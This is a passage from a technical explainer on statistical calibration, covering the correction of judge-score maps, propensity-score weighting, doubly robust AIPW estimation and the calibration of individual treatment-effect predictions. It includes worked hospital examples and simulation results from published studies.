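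Unlabelled answers alone cannot show whether the calibration map is accurate in a new domain. If every answer there has the same score, the true share of correct answers could be 25% or 75% without any difference in the scores. Whatever value the map returns will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of those cases.

### What fresh labels can check

The evaluated system can also change while the prompts and the judge stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a calibration map to one system's answers and computed the mean residual for each of four others. The mean residual was close to zero for a rerun of the same system, a larger model and a version with different instructions. The fourth system was instructed to give poor, confusing answers, and the map overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it still ranked last. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini overrated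 its own code by 0.065 after calibration.

One recommended check is to compute the mean residual on 50 to 200 fresh labels for each system. It can easily catch an error of 0.31 but can miss small ones. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, then 100 labels give a standard error of 0.025, and the check will usually miss a bias of 0.03. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the overall mean. Computing the mean residual separately within several ranges of the score can reveal them.

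When the check fails, Landesberg and Narayan advise refitting the map with labels from the new system or not reporting a level for that system. A simpler repair is to add the mean residual to the estimate. If the newly labeled answers are a random sample of the system's answers, this gives an unbiased estimate of the system's mean however badly the map transfers, for the same reason that AIPW works with any fixed score. It does not correct the errors in individual scores.

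## Calibrating propensity scores used as inverse weights

In the last two sections, we averaged the corrected scores. Researchers studying treatments often divide by them instead, which makes an error in a small probability far more harmful.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a drug helps patients recover. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) the outcome without it, each equal to 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the difference between the recovery rate if everyone took the drug and the rate if nobody did. The hospital sees only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so it has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. That comparison is misleading if doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients. This is an example of confounding, which occurs when a characteristic affects both the treatment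 and the outcome.

Here is an example with 1,000 patients:

| | Patients | Chance of getting the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 500 | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe cases | 500 | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups. But 400 of the 500 treated patients are severe cases, so 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated ones. The drug appears to lower recovery by 14 points.

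### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity score

The propensity score is a patient's chance of getting the drug, given their characteristics. Inverse probability weighting uses it to undo the imbalance. Each treated mild case had a 20% chance of treatment, so it stands for five mild cases and gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Each treated severe case gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 90 mild and 200 severe patients who took the drug and recovered then count as 450 + 250 = 700, which gives a recovery rate of 70%. Each untreated patient gets a weight of one over their chance of *not* being treated, which gives a recovery rate of 60%. The difference, 10 percentage points, is the true effect.

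Let A be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. A classifier estimates the propensity from patients' characteristics, so A is now its label and the estimate s is its score. The weighted estimate of the effect is

(1/n) Σ [A_i Y_i/s_i − (1 − A_i) Y_i/(1 − s_i)].

Among patients with the same characteristics, a share p receive the treatment, so A·Y/s averages p/s times their average Y(1). The estimate is therefore right if s = p and two conditions hold. First, patients with the same measured characteristics must not differ in an unmeasured way that affects both treatment and outcome. Second, every kind of patient must have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated, which is called overlap.

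Calibration alone does not remove confounding. A classifier that gave all 1,000 patients a propensity of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them got the drug. Every weight would then be 2, and the estimate would be the misleading −14 points, because the classifier would not distinguish mild cases from severe ones.

### Why a small error can ruin a weight

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a true propensity of 0.05, and 50 of them receive treatment. With the correct weight of 20, these 50 represent 1,000 patients. If the classifier estimates 0.01 instead, the weight becomes 100, and they represent 5,000. An error of the same size near 0.50 would barely change the weight.

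The usual calibration loss misses this difference because it squares the gap between probabilities. Write m(s) for the true treatment rate among cases with score s. Van der Laan and colleagues, whose 2024 method supplied the cross-fitting procedure described earlier, measure the error by a ratio:

E[(m(s)/s − 1)²].

This is called a chi-squared error, after a statistic that also divides differences by expected values. The ratio m(s)/s is the total weight of the treated cases at that score, divided by the number of cases they should represent. In the example, the ratio is 5 and the squared error is 16.

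Suppose 1% of patients score 0.01 when their true rate is 0.05, and every other score is exactly right. The ordinary calibration loss is 0.000016. It would be the same if every patient had a true rate of 0.5 and a score of 0.496. But the chi-squared error is 0.16 in the first case and about 0.00007 in the second. Both measures are zero for perfectly calibrated scores and differ only in how heavily they weight each error. The ratio above applies to the weights of treated patients; for untreated patients, it uses 1 − m(s) and 1 − s instead.

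### From isotonic map to weights

Van der Laan and colleagues look for the non-increasing function of the score that gives the best weights. Let w(s) be the weight. Its squared error among treated patients is E[A(w(s) − 1/p)²]. Expanding the square gives

E[A·w(s)² − 2w(s)] + a constant,

because A averages to p and cancels the 1/p in the middle term. The unknown p has now dropped out of everything that depends on w, so an analyst can minimise this loss on real data. In a block of b cases of which k are treated, the loss is kw² − 2bw, which is smallest at w = b/k. That is the inverse of the block's treated share. The loss is also one of the Bregman losses that an isotonic fit already minimises, so ordinary PAV software finds the right blocks.

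The full procedure is:

1. Compute an out-of-fold propensity s for every case.
2. Fit one isotonic map to s for the treated arm, with treated cases labelled 1 and untreated cases 0.
3. Fit another map to 1 − s for the untreated arm, with the labels reversed.
4. In each arm, find the smallest fitted value among the cases that received that treatment, and raise any lower values to it.
5. Give each case one over the fitted probability of the treatment it received.

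The ten-case example from the PAV section shows what the weights look like if its positives are treated patients:

| Scores in the block | Cases | Treated | Fitted propensity | Weight of each treated case | Weight of each untreated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 0.30–0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.80–0.95 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – |

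In every block that contains treated patients, the weights of the treated patients add up to the total number of patients in the block. A treated patient can have a large weight only if the block also contains many untreated patients. One extreme score therefore cannot produce a large weight by itself, as it can when the weights are inverses of the uncalibrated scores.

The two lowest-scoring cases have no treated counterpart, so the treated weights add up to 8 instead of 10. Plain inverse weighting still divides by 10, which in effect counts the two missing outcomes as zero. The shortfall is usually small in larger samples. Klaassen and colleagues found that pooled isotonic weights reached at least 99.8% of the correct total in a simulation with 2,000 cases. But if a kind of patient never receives a drug, we can't estimate how it would affect them with any calibration method.

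Step 4 raises the 0 in the bottom block to 1/3, which keeps the weights finite when the analyst applies the map to other patients. It doesn't change any weight in the table, because the block has no treated cases.

If an analyst skips step 3 and subtracts the treated arm's fitted values from 1, a new untreated person who scores 0.92 has an estimated probability of 1 − 1 = 0 of being untreated, and therefore an infinite weight. Truncating the treated arm doesn't prevent this, because it only raises the lowest values. When the untreated arm is truncated separately, its smallest usable value is 1/2, and this person gets a weight of 2.

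Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the chi-squared error of their weights shrinks like n^(−2/3), however many characteristics the classifier uses. The result holds even if the true treatment rate doesn't rise with the score, but it requires every patient's chance of each treatment to stay above some fixed minimum, so it is less reassuring when overlap is poor.

### Simulations with good and poor overlap

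Van der Laan and colleagues tested the weights on data from a 2017 competition in causal inference. The patient characteristics came from a real study of low-birth-weight infants, while the treatment effects were simulated and therefore known. Eight simulated processes each produced 250 datasets of 4,302 cases. The estimates came from AIPW, which starts with predicted outcomes and uses the weights only to correct errors in those predictions, so the results may not apply to plain inverse weighting.

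Four of the processes had poor overlap. In the table, "raw" means the inverse of the uncalibrated propensity, and the spread is the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Process | Weights | Bias | Spread | Typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Raw | 0.17 | 0.072 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 18 | Platt | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.10 | 68% |
| 18 | Isotonic | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.072 | 95% |
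| 20 | Raw | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 20 | Platt | 0.087 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 20 | Isotonic | 0.035 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 92% |
| 22 | Raw | 0.21 | 0.087 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 22 | Platt | 0.14 | 0.087 | 0.14 | 32% |
| 22 | Isotonic | 0.097 | 0.076 | 0.12 | 79% |
| 24 | Raw | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 24 | Platt | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 24 | Isotonic | 0.068 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 92% |

(The Platt figures for process 22 don't quite fit together, since that bias and spread imply a typical error of 0.16.)

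Isotonic weights had the least bias and the best coverage in all four processes. But in processes 20 and 24 they also had the widest spread, and Platt scaling had the lower typical error. The choice in those two processes depends on whether an analyst mainly needs reliable interval coverage, which favors isotonic weights, or the most accurate single estimate, which favors Platt scaling.

Limiting the propensities to between 0.01 and 0.99 raised the bias in all four processes, and in two of them none of the 250 intervals contained the true effect. Choosing the limits from the data gave the same results as the raw weights, to the precision reported.

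When overlap was good, calibration had little to correct. Raw and isotonic weights had the same typical error in each of the other four processes, ranging from 0.013 to 0.061 across processes.

### A failure with nested folds

In simulations for *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, Ballinari and Bearth (2024) got a very different result for isotonic calibration. They also used AIPW, but with nested folds. For each fold, they trained the propensity and outcome models on the other folds, then split the held-out fold into sub-folds. They fitted the calibration map to all but one sub-fold and applied it to the one left out, so no case's weight came from a map fitted to that case.

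The simulations used patients with 30 characteristics and six designs, each combining an easy or difficult outcome model with an easy, difficult or extreme propensity. The table shows the typical error with gradient boosting under the difficult outcome model, over 1,000 samples of 2,000 patients each.

| True propensities | No calibration | Platt | Venn-Abers | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 1.293 |
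| Difficult, 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.086 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.983 |
| Extreme, 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.386 |

Calibration generally did well. In the extreme design, Venn-Abers raised coverage from 7.5% to 93%. But plain isotonic calibration did very badly even in the easy design, where no patient's true weight exceeds 4. Ballinari and Bearth explain that it pushed some propensities to 0 or 1, and they advise against using it. Venn-Abers also uses isotonic fits but avoids exact 0s and 1s, so its success supports their explanation.

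With a random forest and the easiest design, the error of isotonic calibration roughly halved each time the sample doubled, from 1.216 at 2,000 cases to 0.608 at 4,000 and 0.309 at 8,000. A fixed number of patients with enormous weights would produce this pattern.

Nested folds would create such patients. Suppose there are five folds with five sub-folds each, which makes 25 maps, each fitted on four sub-folds and applied to the fifth. The fifth has a quarter as many treated patients as the other four combined, so an average of about 0.25 treated patients per map will score below every treated patient used to fit it. That adds up to about six patients over all 25 maps, however large the sample, and many of them will get a fitted propensity of exactly 0. Similarly, many untreated patients who score above every untreated patient used to fit their map will get a fitted propensity of exactly 1.

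Ballinari and Bearth also tried the other methods on records of 80,706 unemployed people in Switzerland, of whom 2,412 took a language course. On the full data, the estimated effect using a random forest was about −0.59 months of employment over the next half-year, with or without calibration. Over ten random samples, each an eighth of the data, the estimates averaged −0.70 without calibration and −0.66 with Platt scaling, so calibration closed only about a third of the gap to the full-data estimate. On one such sample, the change was larger than average, from −0.73 to −0.61.

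One suggestion is to choose the calibration method with the lowest Brier score. This is a reasonable first check, but errors in very low propensities barely change the Brier score. Averaging A/s² − 2/s over held-out cases, where A is 1 for treated cases and 0 for untreated ones and s is the fitted propensity, measures errors in the treated arm's weights directly, and a matching quantity does the same for the untreated arm. The treated-arm average is infinite if any treated case has a fitted propensity of 0, which is appropriate because that case's weight would also be infinite.

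### Five ways to split the data

Klaassen and colleagues set out to test whether the splitting scheme explained such conflicting results. They compared one uncalibrated scheme with four calibrated ones, using logistic regression, random forests and LightGBM (a boosted-tree program) for the propensity. They ran 100 repetitions of each of four designs:

- **Logistic:** 20 correlated characteristics and a treatment that follows a logistic model.
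- **Drug:** simulated patients whose treatment depends on sex, age and severity through tree-like rules.
- **Nonlinear:** a complicated outcome, but a logistic treatment model with only four characteristics.
- **Unbalanced:** only 10% of cases treated.

The sample sizes ranged from 100 to 8,000, and the clipping limits were 10⁻¹², 0.01 and 0.1. The next table gives the typical error of AIPW with LightGBM propensities, at 4,000 cases for the unbalanced design and 2,000 for the others. All calibrated rows use isotonic regression.

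| Scheme | Logistic | Drug | Nonlinear | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| No calibration, clipped at 1% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Nested, with the training folds split in two | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Two halves, one to train and one to calibrate, then swapped | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| One map per fold | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
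| One map for all out-of-fold scores | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The per-fold and pooled maps were stable with a clipping limit of only 10⁻¹². The nested and two-half schemes needed clipping at 1% to work with isotonic regression. The difference was clearest with logistic regression, which had little miscalibration. In the drug design, its error was 0.11 without calibration or with a pooled map, but 0.20 with two halves and 0.23 with nested folds.

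The random forests gave some patients propensities of exactly 0 or 1. Without calibration, and with clipping only at 10⁻¹², typical errors exceeded ten million in every design. Calibrating with a pooled isotonic map reduced them to between 0.06 and 0.11.

Calibration mattered even more for plain inverse weighting, which has no outcome model to limit the effect of poor weights. With LightGBM, the pooled map cut the typical error from 1.77 to 0.16 in the logistic design and from 8.45 to 0.11 in the unbalanced one. In the nonlinear design, where treatment followed a logistic model, it cut LightGBM's error from 2.07 to 0.43, but logistic regression had an error of only 0.08 with or without calibration. LightGBM's remaining error probably came from grouping loss, which no map of the score can remove.

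Klaassen and colleagues also tested a partially linear model, which assumes the same effect for everyone. It subtracts the propensity from the treatment instead of dividing by it, so extreme propensities do little harm. Calibration helped much less in this model, and in the unbalanced design the pooled map raised the typical error with LightGBM from 0.06 to 0.09. This is an exception to their conclusion that calibration does no harm when the splitting scheme is suitable. The two-half scheme was much worse, and its estimates were biased for both tree-based methods.

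Other methods choose weights that balance the patients' characteristics directly, without estimating and inverting a propensity. On the drug design, with a simple linear outcome model, two such methods had typical errors of 0.093 and 0.094, compared with 0.095 to 0.097 for pooled isotonic calibration. Calibration is therefore a good way to correct machine-learned propensities, but these results are no reason to prefer it to direct balancing when there are only a few characteristics to balance.

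### What caused the instability

Van der Laan and colleagues attribute the failure in Ballinari and Bearth's simulations to fitting only the treated arm and subtracting the result from 1. Klaassen and colleagues think small calibration sets are the more likely cause, because their own pooled and per-fold calibration maps were stable without separate fits for the two arms.

Neither explanation is complete. With two treatments and one set of cases, fitting the arms separately gives complementary probabilities. If the treated arm's map assigns 1/3 to a block, the untreated arm's map assigns it 2/3, so the second fit can make a difference only through its truncation. With three or more treatments, each arm does need its own fit. Small calibration sets are not a full explanation either. With five folds, a per-fold map uses only 400 of 2,000 labels, yet those maps were stable, and Ballinari and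 Bearth's errors were still large with 8,000 cases.

A better explanation is whether the analyst fits the map to the same cases that it will weight. If so, a treated patient's fitted propensity can't be 0, because the patient's own label raises the block's treated share above 0. Similarly, an untreated patient's fitted propensity can't be 1. The pooled and per-fold maps have this protection, but neither kind of nested map does. The two-half scheme is a puzzle because it needed clipping even though, according to its published description, it also fits each map to the cases it weights.

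The protection comes from reusing each patient's treatment label, which cross-fitting normally avoids. Klaassen and colleagues prove that this reuse is acceptable in large samples if the calibration maps come from a simple enough class, such as monotone functions, and the models' errors shrink fast enough. Their proof also assumes that the fitted propensities stay away from 0 and 1. Nested folds lose the protection because they don't reuse the labels, so an analyst who prefers them should use Venn-Abers or Platt scaling, or at least truncate each arm separately.

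### Whether logistic regression benefits

Two earlier studies differ on which classifiers need this correction. In work that first appeared in 2022, Rom Gutman, Ehud Karavani and Yishai Shimoni found that Platt scaling improved inverse weighting substantially for boosted trees but hardly at all for logistic regression, as Klaassen and colleagues report. Shachi Deshpande and Volodymyr Kuleshov (2023) found large improvements even for logistic regression. They split the data once, training on one part and calibrating on the other.

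Klaassen and colleagues trace the disagreement to the simulated data. In Deshpande and Kuleshov's drug example, fixed rules determined who got the drug, so the true propensities were all 0 or 1. Logistic regression produces a smooth curve and fits such rules badly. Klaassen and colleagues used similar rules in their own drug simulation but added chance to the treatment decision, and the large gain from calibration disappeared. With plain inverse weighting, the typical error for logistic regression was 0.12 before calibration and 0.11 after.

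Calibration can still help logistic regression when treatment is partly a matter of chance. In the logistic design, pooled isotonic calibration lowered the typical error of the logistic regression estimates from 0.16 to 0.09, almost entirely by reducing their spread. The model had the right form, but with 20 characteristics and 2,000 cases, its estimates of the lowest and highest propensities were probably noisy enough to produce some very large weights.

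## Calibrating both models in a doubly robust estimate

The studies in the previous section calibrated only the propensity model. AIPW also uses an outcome model, which predicts each patient's outcome with and without the treatment. When one of the two models is poor, AIPW's confidence interval is normally not valid, but calibrating both models can make it valid.

Let q₁ be a patient's predicted outcome with the drug and q₀ the prediction without it. As before, s is the estimated propensity, A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and Y is the observed outcome. The AIPW estimate of the average treatment effect is the average over all patients of

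q₁ − q₀ + A(Y − q₁)/s − (1 − A)(Y − q₀)/(1 − s).

The difference q₁ − q₀ is the outcome model's estimate of the treatment's effect on the patient. The remaining terms correct this estimate using the model's observed errors, weighted by inverse propensity.

Write p for the true propensity and μ₁ for the true expected outcome with the drug. If the models are fixed in advance, the bias in the estimated mean outcome with the drug is

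E[(p/s − 1)(μ₁ − q₁)].

Each patient's contribution to the bias is the relative error in the weight times the error in the outcome prediction. The bias is zero if either model is exactly right, so statisticians call the estimate doubly robust. In the hospital example, mild cases had a 20% chance of getting the drug and a 90% chance of recovering with it. Suppose the models estimate these chances at 25% and 85%. The weights are then 20% too low and the predictions are 5 points too low, so the estimated recovery rate for mild cases is off by 20% of 5 points, or 1 point. Halving both errors would reduce the error in the estimate to a quarter of a point.

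### Why one good model does not guarantee a valid interval

The AIPW estimate approaches the true effect as the sample grows if at least one of the two models approaches the truth. For a confidence interval to be valid, the bias must also shrink faster than the interval's width, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). Otherwise, the interval won't contain the true effect as often as it should. The size of the bias is at most about the product of the two models' typical errors, so the standard theory requires that product to shrink faster than n^(−1/2). This holds if both errors shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4).

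Suppose instead that the outcome model's error shrinks like n^(−0.3) and the error in the weights like n^(−0.1). Their product shrinks like n^(−0.4), which is slower than the standard error's n^(−0.5). If the bias is as large as the product allows and equals one standard error at 1,000 patients, a 95% interval contains the true effect 83% of the time. With a million patients, the bias is 16 times smaller but the standard error is 32 times smaller, so coverage drops to 49% even though the estimate is more accurate.

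### The procedure

*Doubly robust inference via calibration*, first released in 2024 and revised in 2026, proposes a remedy called calibrated debiased machine learning. For a treatment effect, the steps are:

1. Divide the patients into folds. For each fold, train an outcome model and a propensity model on the other folds, then predict for the patients in the fold left out.
2. Pool the out-of-fold outcome predictions. Fit one isotonic map from q₁ to Y among treated patients and another from q₀ to Y among untreated patients.
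3. Pool the out-of-fold propensities and fit an isotonic map for each arm, as in the propensity-only method.
4. Apply the maps to every patient's predictions and put the corrected values into the AIPW formula.

As in the propensity-only method, the analyst fits the maps to all the patients, because the argument below depends on identities that hold exactly on the sample. Fitting the maps adds an error of about n^(−1/3), which is smaller than the n^(−1/4) rate that matters in the theorem.

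Mark van der Laan (2014) and David Benkeser and colleagues (2017) obtained a similar guarantee by repeatedly updating both models, fitting extra regressions in each round. Isotonic calibration takes a single pass and can be done with standard software.

### How calibration removes the leading bias

An isotonic fit is calibrated on its own data, so the treated patients satisfy

Σ h(q₁)(Y − q₁) = 0

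for every function h of the corrected prediction. In words, the errors of the outcome model average to zero against anything computed from its own predictions.

Using 1/s in place of the true weight 1/p changes the AIPW sum by (1/s − 1/p)(Y − q₁) for each treated patient. The weight error, 1/s − 1/p, is the sum of its average among treated patients with the same prediction q₁ and each patient's departure from that average. The average depends only on q₁, so it can serve as h in the equation, and its total contribution is zero. Nobody has to estimate this average, because the equation holds for every h.

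Suppose an outcome model predicts a 60% recovery rate for a group of patients who each have a 70% chance of recovering, and their weights are 50% too high. The weighted errors should add 10 percentage points to the prediction, but they add 15. Calibration moves the prediction to about 70%. The errors then average about zero, so weighting them too heavily makes little difference.

Calibrated weights protect against poor outcome predictions in a similar way. In the ten-case example, one block held three patients, one of whom was treated and had a weight of 3. If the outcome predictions for all three are 10 points too low, the block's total is 30 points too low. The treated patient's expected error is 10 points, and multiplying it by 3 adds back the missing 30. An analyst who calibrates both models doesn't have to know which one is weak.

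### Partial orthogonality

A patient's weight error can differ from the average for patients with the same prediction. These differences average to zero among those patients, so they cause bias only if they are related to the patients' true expected outcomes.

Suppose the outcome predictions are typically wrong by e. Patients with the same prediction then have true expected outcomes that differ by about e. If the average weight error changes gradually with the true expected outcome, it also differs by about e among these patients. The remaining bias is about the product of these two differences, or e². In the example above, e shrinks like n^(−0.3), so the bias shrinks like n^(−0.6), which is fast enough even though the error in the weights shrinks only like n^(−0.1).

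The main theorem of *Doubly robust inference via calibration* applies when both models are calibrated. If one model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the estimate is approximately normal around the true effect in large samples, even if the other model improves arbitrarily slowly or converges to a wrong answer.

The theorem assumes partial orthogonality. When the outcome model is better, this means roughly that once an analyst knows a patient's predicted outcome, learning the true expected outcome would reveal little more about the error in the weight. When the propensity model is better, the two models swap roles.

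The condition can fail when both models are wrong about the same patients. Suppose that among patients with a predicted recovery rate of 60%, half have a true rate of 65% and half 55%, because the outcome model omits an interaction between age and severity. The propensity model omits it too, so the weights are 20% too high for the first half and 20% too low for the second. The weighted errors are +6 points for the first half and −4 for the second, so on average the estimate is 1 point too high. Calibration cannot help, because the two halves have the same prediction and their errors already average zero. Halving the outcome errors alone would halve the bias, while halving the weight errors as well would cut it to a quarter.

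An analyst cannot check the condition directly, since it involves the true outcome and propensity functions. If it fails, the usual guarantee based on the product of the errors still applies, with a bound on the remaining bias no worse than before. Theorists have proved that no method can improve on the standard doubly robust estimate without some extra assumption.

The n^(−1/4) rate is also hard to reach. For a general function of d characteristics with β derivatives, the error of a good flexible method shrinks like n^(−β/(2β + d)), which is faster than n^(−1/4) only if β is greater than d/2. With ten characteristics, the function needs more than five derivatives. The rate is much easier to reach if the function has a simpler structure, such as a sum of separate effects for each characteristic.

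### Which standard error to use

The ordinary AIPW standard error is valid in large samples if both models converge to the truth, even if one does so very slowly. If one model converges to a wrong answer, as a logistic regression does when it omits an important interaction, the ordinary formula gives the wrong variance, but the bootstrap still gives a valid interval. The analyst resamples patients within each fold, keeps their original out-of-fold predictions, refits only the isotonic maps, and uses the standard deviation of the new estimates as the standard error. Because the original models are not refit, even 10,000 repetitions take little compute. Alternatively, the analyst can use a corrected formula that estimates the missing terms from averages within the isotonic blocks. Either method is a safer default than the ordinary standard error, since an analyst rarely knows whether both models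 converge to the truth.

One experiment tested these intervals on 5,000 simulated datasets at each of several sample sizes from 250 to 10,000, with one of the two models deliberately wrong. The ordinary intervals contained the true effect too often or too rarely, depending on which model was wrong. The bootstrap and the corrected formula performed about equally well. The calibrated estimate had less bias and better coverage than AIPW and the repeated-updating method of Benkeser and colleagues. When both models were right, all the methods performed similarly.

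When one model is wrong, the theory behind a valid bootstrap interval still covers each fixed population, but some populations very close to it may need an enormous sample before the interval becomes reliable. The possible distortion grows with the error in the wrong model, so it is still worth making both models as good as possible.

### Benchmarks with simulated outcomes

A second experiment was closer to the n^(−0.3) and n^(−0.1) example. The outcome was a sum of separate effects, which boosted trees could learn easily. The propensity was harder to estimate because it was a rough function of up to 16 characteristics, and a random forest was used for it. With one or two characteristics, AIPW and the calibrated estimate did about equally well. As the number grew, AIPW's coverage fell sharply, while the calibrated estimate's coverage stayed closer to 95% and its typical error was smaller.

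The third experiment used benchmark datasets that combine real characteristics with simulated outcomes, and fit both models with boosted trees. In the table, the value before each arrow is for AIPW and the value after it is for the calibrated estimate. Bias and typical error are given as multiples of the average absolute effect, and the last column gives the width of the calibrated interval relative to AIPW's.

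| Data | Bias | Typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 competition, process 18 | 0.37 → 0.17 | 1.01 → 0.61 | 21% → 71% | 2.1 |
| 2017 competition, process 20 | 1.82 → 0.53 | 2.16 → 1.48 | 29% → 89% | 2.0 |
| 2017 competition, process 22 | 0.040 → 0.022 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 40% → 80% | 1.8 |
| 2017 competition, process 24 | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.37 → 0.27 | 30% → 90% | 2.0 |
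| 2018 competition, 10,000 cases | 1.47 → 1.50 | 16.7 → 16.7 | 63% → 73% | 3.1 |
| Infant health | 0.129 → 0.132 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 58% → 55% | 1.0 |
| Job training, CPS data | 0.105 → 0.070 | 0.19 → 0.33 | 14% → 65% | 13 |
| Job training, PSID data | 0.042 → 0.024 | 0.19 → 0.43 | 48% → 83% | 5.1 |
| Twins | 0.060 → 0.057 | 0.112 → 0.110 | 96% → 96% | 1.0 |

In the four 2017 processes with strong confounding, calibration cut the bias by 45 to 72% and greatly improved coverage, partly by making the intervals about twice as wide. In the other four, AIPW's coverage was already at least 96% and calibration changed little. In the job-training data, calibration made the intervals 5 to 13 times as wide and roughly doubled the typical error, and coverage was still below 95%.

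Calibration can also make the estimate much worse. On the 2018 competition data with 2,500 cases, it raised the typical error from about 1,300 times the average effect to about 26,000 times. The estimate was unusable with or without calibration.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from calibrating the outcome model, because AIPW used truncated propensities and the calibrated estimate did not. The published rule set the lower limit in the CPS data at about 2%, but only 1% of the people in those data received the training, so truncation may explain much of AIPW's poor coverage there. In the propensity-only study described earlier, isotonic weights had higher coverage than the calibrated doubly robust estimate on three of the same four 2017 processes and were one point lower on process 22. The two studies may not be directly comparable, since they may have fitted their models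 differently, but the benchmarks give little reason to think that calibrating the outcome model as well added much.

### Calibrating predicted effects for individual patients

A drug's effect can vary widely between patients, so besides estimating the average effect, researchers train models to predict the effect for each patient from their characteristics. Such a model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted effect of 10 points, the average effect is 10 points, and likewise for every other predicted value. Giving the drug only to patients with a positive predicted effect is then at least as good, on average, as treating everyone or treating no one.

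Calibrating the two outcome models separately and subtracting their predictions can give the wrong treatment effect. In the hospital example, 58% of treated patients and 72% of untreated patients recovered. If one model always predicts 58% for treatment and the other always predicts 72% for no treatment, each is perfectly calibrated within its own group. The difference between their predictions is −14 points, but the true effect is +10 points for everyone.

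Van der Laan and colleagues introduced causal isotonic calibration in 2023. Nobody observes an individual effect, so the method uses an estimated effect as the label, which is the patient's term in the AIPW formula at the start of this section.

If both models are exactly right for a treated mild case, then q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.8 and s = 0.2. The label is 0.1 + 0.1/0.2 = 0.6 if the patient recovers and 0.1 − 0.9/0.2 = −4.4 if the patient doesn't. Neither number is a plausible effect for one patient, but 90% of these patients recover, so the labels average 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 4.4 = 0.1, which is the true effect.

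Isotonic regression of these labels on the predicted effects gives the calibration map. Each block's value is its mean label, which is an AIPW estimate of the average effect for the patients in that block.

The noise in the labels makes this harder than calibrating a classifier. Across the hospital's patients, the labels have a variance of about 1.1, while a label of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. The error bound for isotonic regression depends on the variance divided by the number of cases. Other things being equal, calibrating with these labels therefore takes at least four times as many patients for the same precision.

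The assumption that higher predictions mean larger effects has some empirical support. Van der Laan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Raaz Dwivedi and colleagues, who found that effect predictors in real experiments were often poorly calibrated but could still rank groups of patients correctly.

### Cross-calibration and its guarantee

Cross-calibration follows the pooled procedure described earlier for classifiers, except that both the predicted effect and the label for each left-out patient come from models trained on the other folds. For a new patient, the analyst applies the single isotonic map to the prediction from each fold's model and takes the median. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a separate map in each fold before taking the median.

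For a predictor trained on separate data, van der Laan and colleagues prove that the mean squared calibration error shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−2/3) + (combined error of the propensity and outcome models)²,

where n is the number of patients used to fit the map, and the combined error is the typical size of the product of the two models' errors. In a randomised trial the propensity is known, so the second term vanishes even if the outcome model is wrong. The result doesn't require the true effects to rise with the predictions, and the original predictor can be arbitrarily bad. It does require good overlap and measurements of every characteristic that affects both treatment and outcome.

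The guarantee for the cross-calibrated version relies on the theorem about medians that the earlier example of three rain forecasters contradicts, so simulations are better evidence for that version.

*Orthogonal Causal Calibration* (2024) proposes a more general framework that also allows other calibration methods, such as Platt scaling and histogram binning. The framework covers other kinds of effect, including some that researchers can estimate despite unmeasured confounding by using an instrumental variable (one that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment).

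### Simulated effect predictors

Van der Laan and colleagues tested the pooled version in two simulated designs, running each 1,000 times. The first had a yes-or-no outcome and four characteristics with nonlinear effects. The second had a continuous outcome and more than 100 characteristics, 20 of which affected both treatment and outcome. For samples of 1,000 patients, the table gives the size of the average error among the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted effects and the tenth with the highest. The lasso is a linear method that drops weak predictors.

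| Design and predictor | Lowest tenth, before → after | Highest tenth, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First, deep boosted trees | 0.67 → 0.02 | 0.74 → 0.03 |
| First, random forest | 0.34 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.03 |
| First, lasso | 0.00 → 0.05 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Second, random forest | 0.80 → 0.03 | 0.41 → 0.01 |
| Second, lasso | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| Second, boosted trees after lasso screening | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.08 |

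Calibration helped most with deep trees and random forests, which can fit the noise in the labels. In the first design, an effect on the recovery rate must lie between −1 and 1, so errors of 0.67 and 0.74 made the raw predictions useless for deciding whom to treat. Calibration also reduced the mean squared error of the tree-based predictors and left the lasso's about the same.

Boosted trees with lasso screening were an exception. Even with 10,000 patients, calibration raised their average error from 0.03 to 0.10 in the lowest tenth and from 0.00 to 0.06 in the highest. Their calibration error over all patients still fell substantially. Both can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average for a tenth but not in a mean squared error.

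In both designs the propensity model could learn the true propensities, even where the outcome model was wrong. The simulations therefore show little about how well the method works in an observational study where both models are poor.
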